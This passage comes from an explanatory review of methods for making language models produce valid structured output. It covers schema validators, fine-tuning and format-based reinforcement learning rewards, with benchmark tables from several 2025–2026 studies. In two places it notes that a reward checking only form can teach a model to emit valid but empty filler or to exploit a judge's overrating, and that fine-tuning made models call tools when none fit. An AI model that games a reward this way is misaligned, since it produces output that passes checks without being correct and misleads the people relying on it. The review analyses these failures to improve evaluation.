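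Without fine-tuning or enforcement, Mistral-7B scored zero on both measures, and the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.1%. The test accepted a reply only if all of it was valid JSON, so code fences and introductory text probably caused most of the failures. Removing them before the test might have recovered much of the difference without either method.

Content similarity uses a language model to measure how close each value is in meaning to the reference value, so a score of 92.9% doesn't mean that 92.9% of values were right. Two opposite labels with similar wording could score well above zero.

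Rewriting a record can swap its values. In one test, the text was "Near The Rice Boat you can visit coffee shop called Giraffe," but the rewritten record named the coffee shop The Rice Boat and put it near Giraffe. The record is valid and both names appear in the text, so even a check that every value comes from the source would miss the error.

If the first reply contains no label and the schema requires one, the second model has to invent it, unless "unclear" is a permitted label. The tests also used imitations of model replies instead of real replies from another model, so errors from both models could add up in practice.

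### Does fine-tuning carry over to new formats?

Developers can also train a model to follow formats. They usually start with fine-tuning and sometimes add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) applied both to four open-weight models, using 800 documents for training and 300 for testing. The task was to reorganize a text in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and tables, without changing its content. For Qwen3-8B, the score for similarity of meaning rose from 0.935 to 0.951, but the structure score rose only from 0.9700 to 0.9708. The largest gain in structure score across the four models was 0.007.

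These structure scores aren't enough to show whether the training worked. A language model summarizes both the output and the reference, and a program compares the summaries to calculate the score. A summary doesn't preserve a broken table or an unclosed code block, so the reward did little to discourage them. The researchers acknowledge that the score can miss small formatting errors and suggest using programs that check the format directly. The test documents also came from the same process as the training documents, so the scores don't show how well the model handles new formats.

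*SLOT* provides a better test, because two of its five test sets had no training examples. One is ToTTo, which contains descriptions of table data, and the other contains software bug reports. The table shows Mistral-7B's results with different training data. Each result gives the percentage of valid records first, then content similarity in percent.

| Training data | Three familiar sets | ToTTo | Bug reports |
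|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 99.9 / 92.9 | 11.8 / 37.3 | 20.7 / 25.5 |
| Varied synthetic examples | 99.0 / 83.1 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 88.1 / 81.7 |
| Both | 99.8 / 94.0 | 98.3 / 96.7 | 93.1 / 85.9 |

Training on the public datasets made the model nearly perfect on those datasets and unreliable on the others. A developer who tested it only on familiar formats would have missed this. Training on the 126,000 synthetic examples, which the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote across many industries and schema types, fixed most of the problem. The variety of the training formats therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the synthetic set was also much larger.

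### A schema checker as the reward

Fine-tuning needs correct records to imitate, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, couldn't produce enough of them for complicated schemas. A validator can score a reply without a correct record to compare it with, so they used one as a reward, along with a learned reward model. Training then depends on how each reply compares with the others:

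Advantage of a reply = its reward − average reward of the other replies to the same prompt

If every reply fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore gave each reply partial credit based on the share of its tokens that were correct. They also trained the model to write comments about the structure as it went. In a short trial with Llama-3.2-3B, the share of records that passed rose from 28.5% to 31.2% with a pass-or-fail reward, 35.6% with partial credit, and 44.9% with comments. A pipeline that uses this method needs a parser that ignores comments, because strict JSON doesn't allow them.

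The main test used 3,746 schemas held out of training. Some included instructions in a field's description or required a string full of backslashes and quotation marks. Other tests measured whether the answers were correct. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B: before | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
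| Valid records, new schemas | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| School mathematics in JSON | 95.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| General knowledge in JSON | 71.8 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Tool calls in JSON | 24.1 | 52.7 | 70.1 | 35.7 | 64.1 | 57.0 |
| Makes no call when none fits | 60.1 | 25.5 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 47.2 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning produced far more valid records than fine-tuning did, on schemas that neither model had seen. About a fifth of the larger model's records still failed, so a trained model still needs a validator.

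Better formatting didn't reliably improve the answers. After reinforcement learning, the larger model lost five points on school mathematics, and the smaller one lost more than four on general knowledge. The paper's scores on a harder mathematics test are difficult to trust, because the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.6% and GPT-4o only 41.4%.

The last row shows that fine-tuning made both models much more likely to call a tool when none was suitable, a side effect that a format test would miss. The training data included about 50,000 tool-calling examples, which may have taught the models to call a tool whenever the prompt offers one. A labelling model could similarly learn to fill in a record for a text that contains nothing to extract. Reinforcement learning avoided the increase in unsuitable tool calls in the larger model but not in the smaller one, which also did worse on tool calls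 overall than it did with fine-tuning.

### Rewarding the form without the content

A reward for valid structure, like a validator, can't detect a wrong value. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a reply 1 point if it has every required field with the right type, 0.5 if it is valid JSON but fails that test, and 0 otherwise. The project uses this reward alongside several others. On its own, it could teach a model to write short, safe filler.

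The format rewards in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) check field names, allowed values and lengths, but can't distinguish text based on the prompt from generic filler. The paper therefore adds a reward from a model judge instructed to ignore the formatting and score only the content. The judge can make mistakes too, and training will favour whatever it overrates.

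Format training can improve the structure of a model's output much more than its content. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports that 85.4% of replies to mathematics questions had the right JSON structure with its method, compared with 58.2% after fine-tuning and 25.5% before any training. Those figures don't measure whether the mathematics was right. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured output from images, used a training reward based on both the accuracy of the values and whether the record fitted the schema. For a model with three billion parameters, this training greatly increased the share of valid records but only slightly increased the share of correct values. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to learn much from its own replies and would learn more by imitating a stronger model's records.
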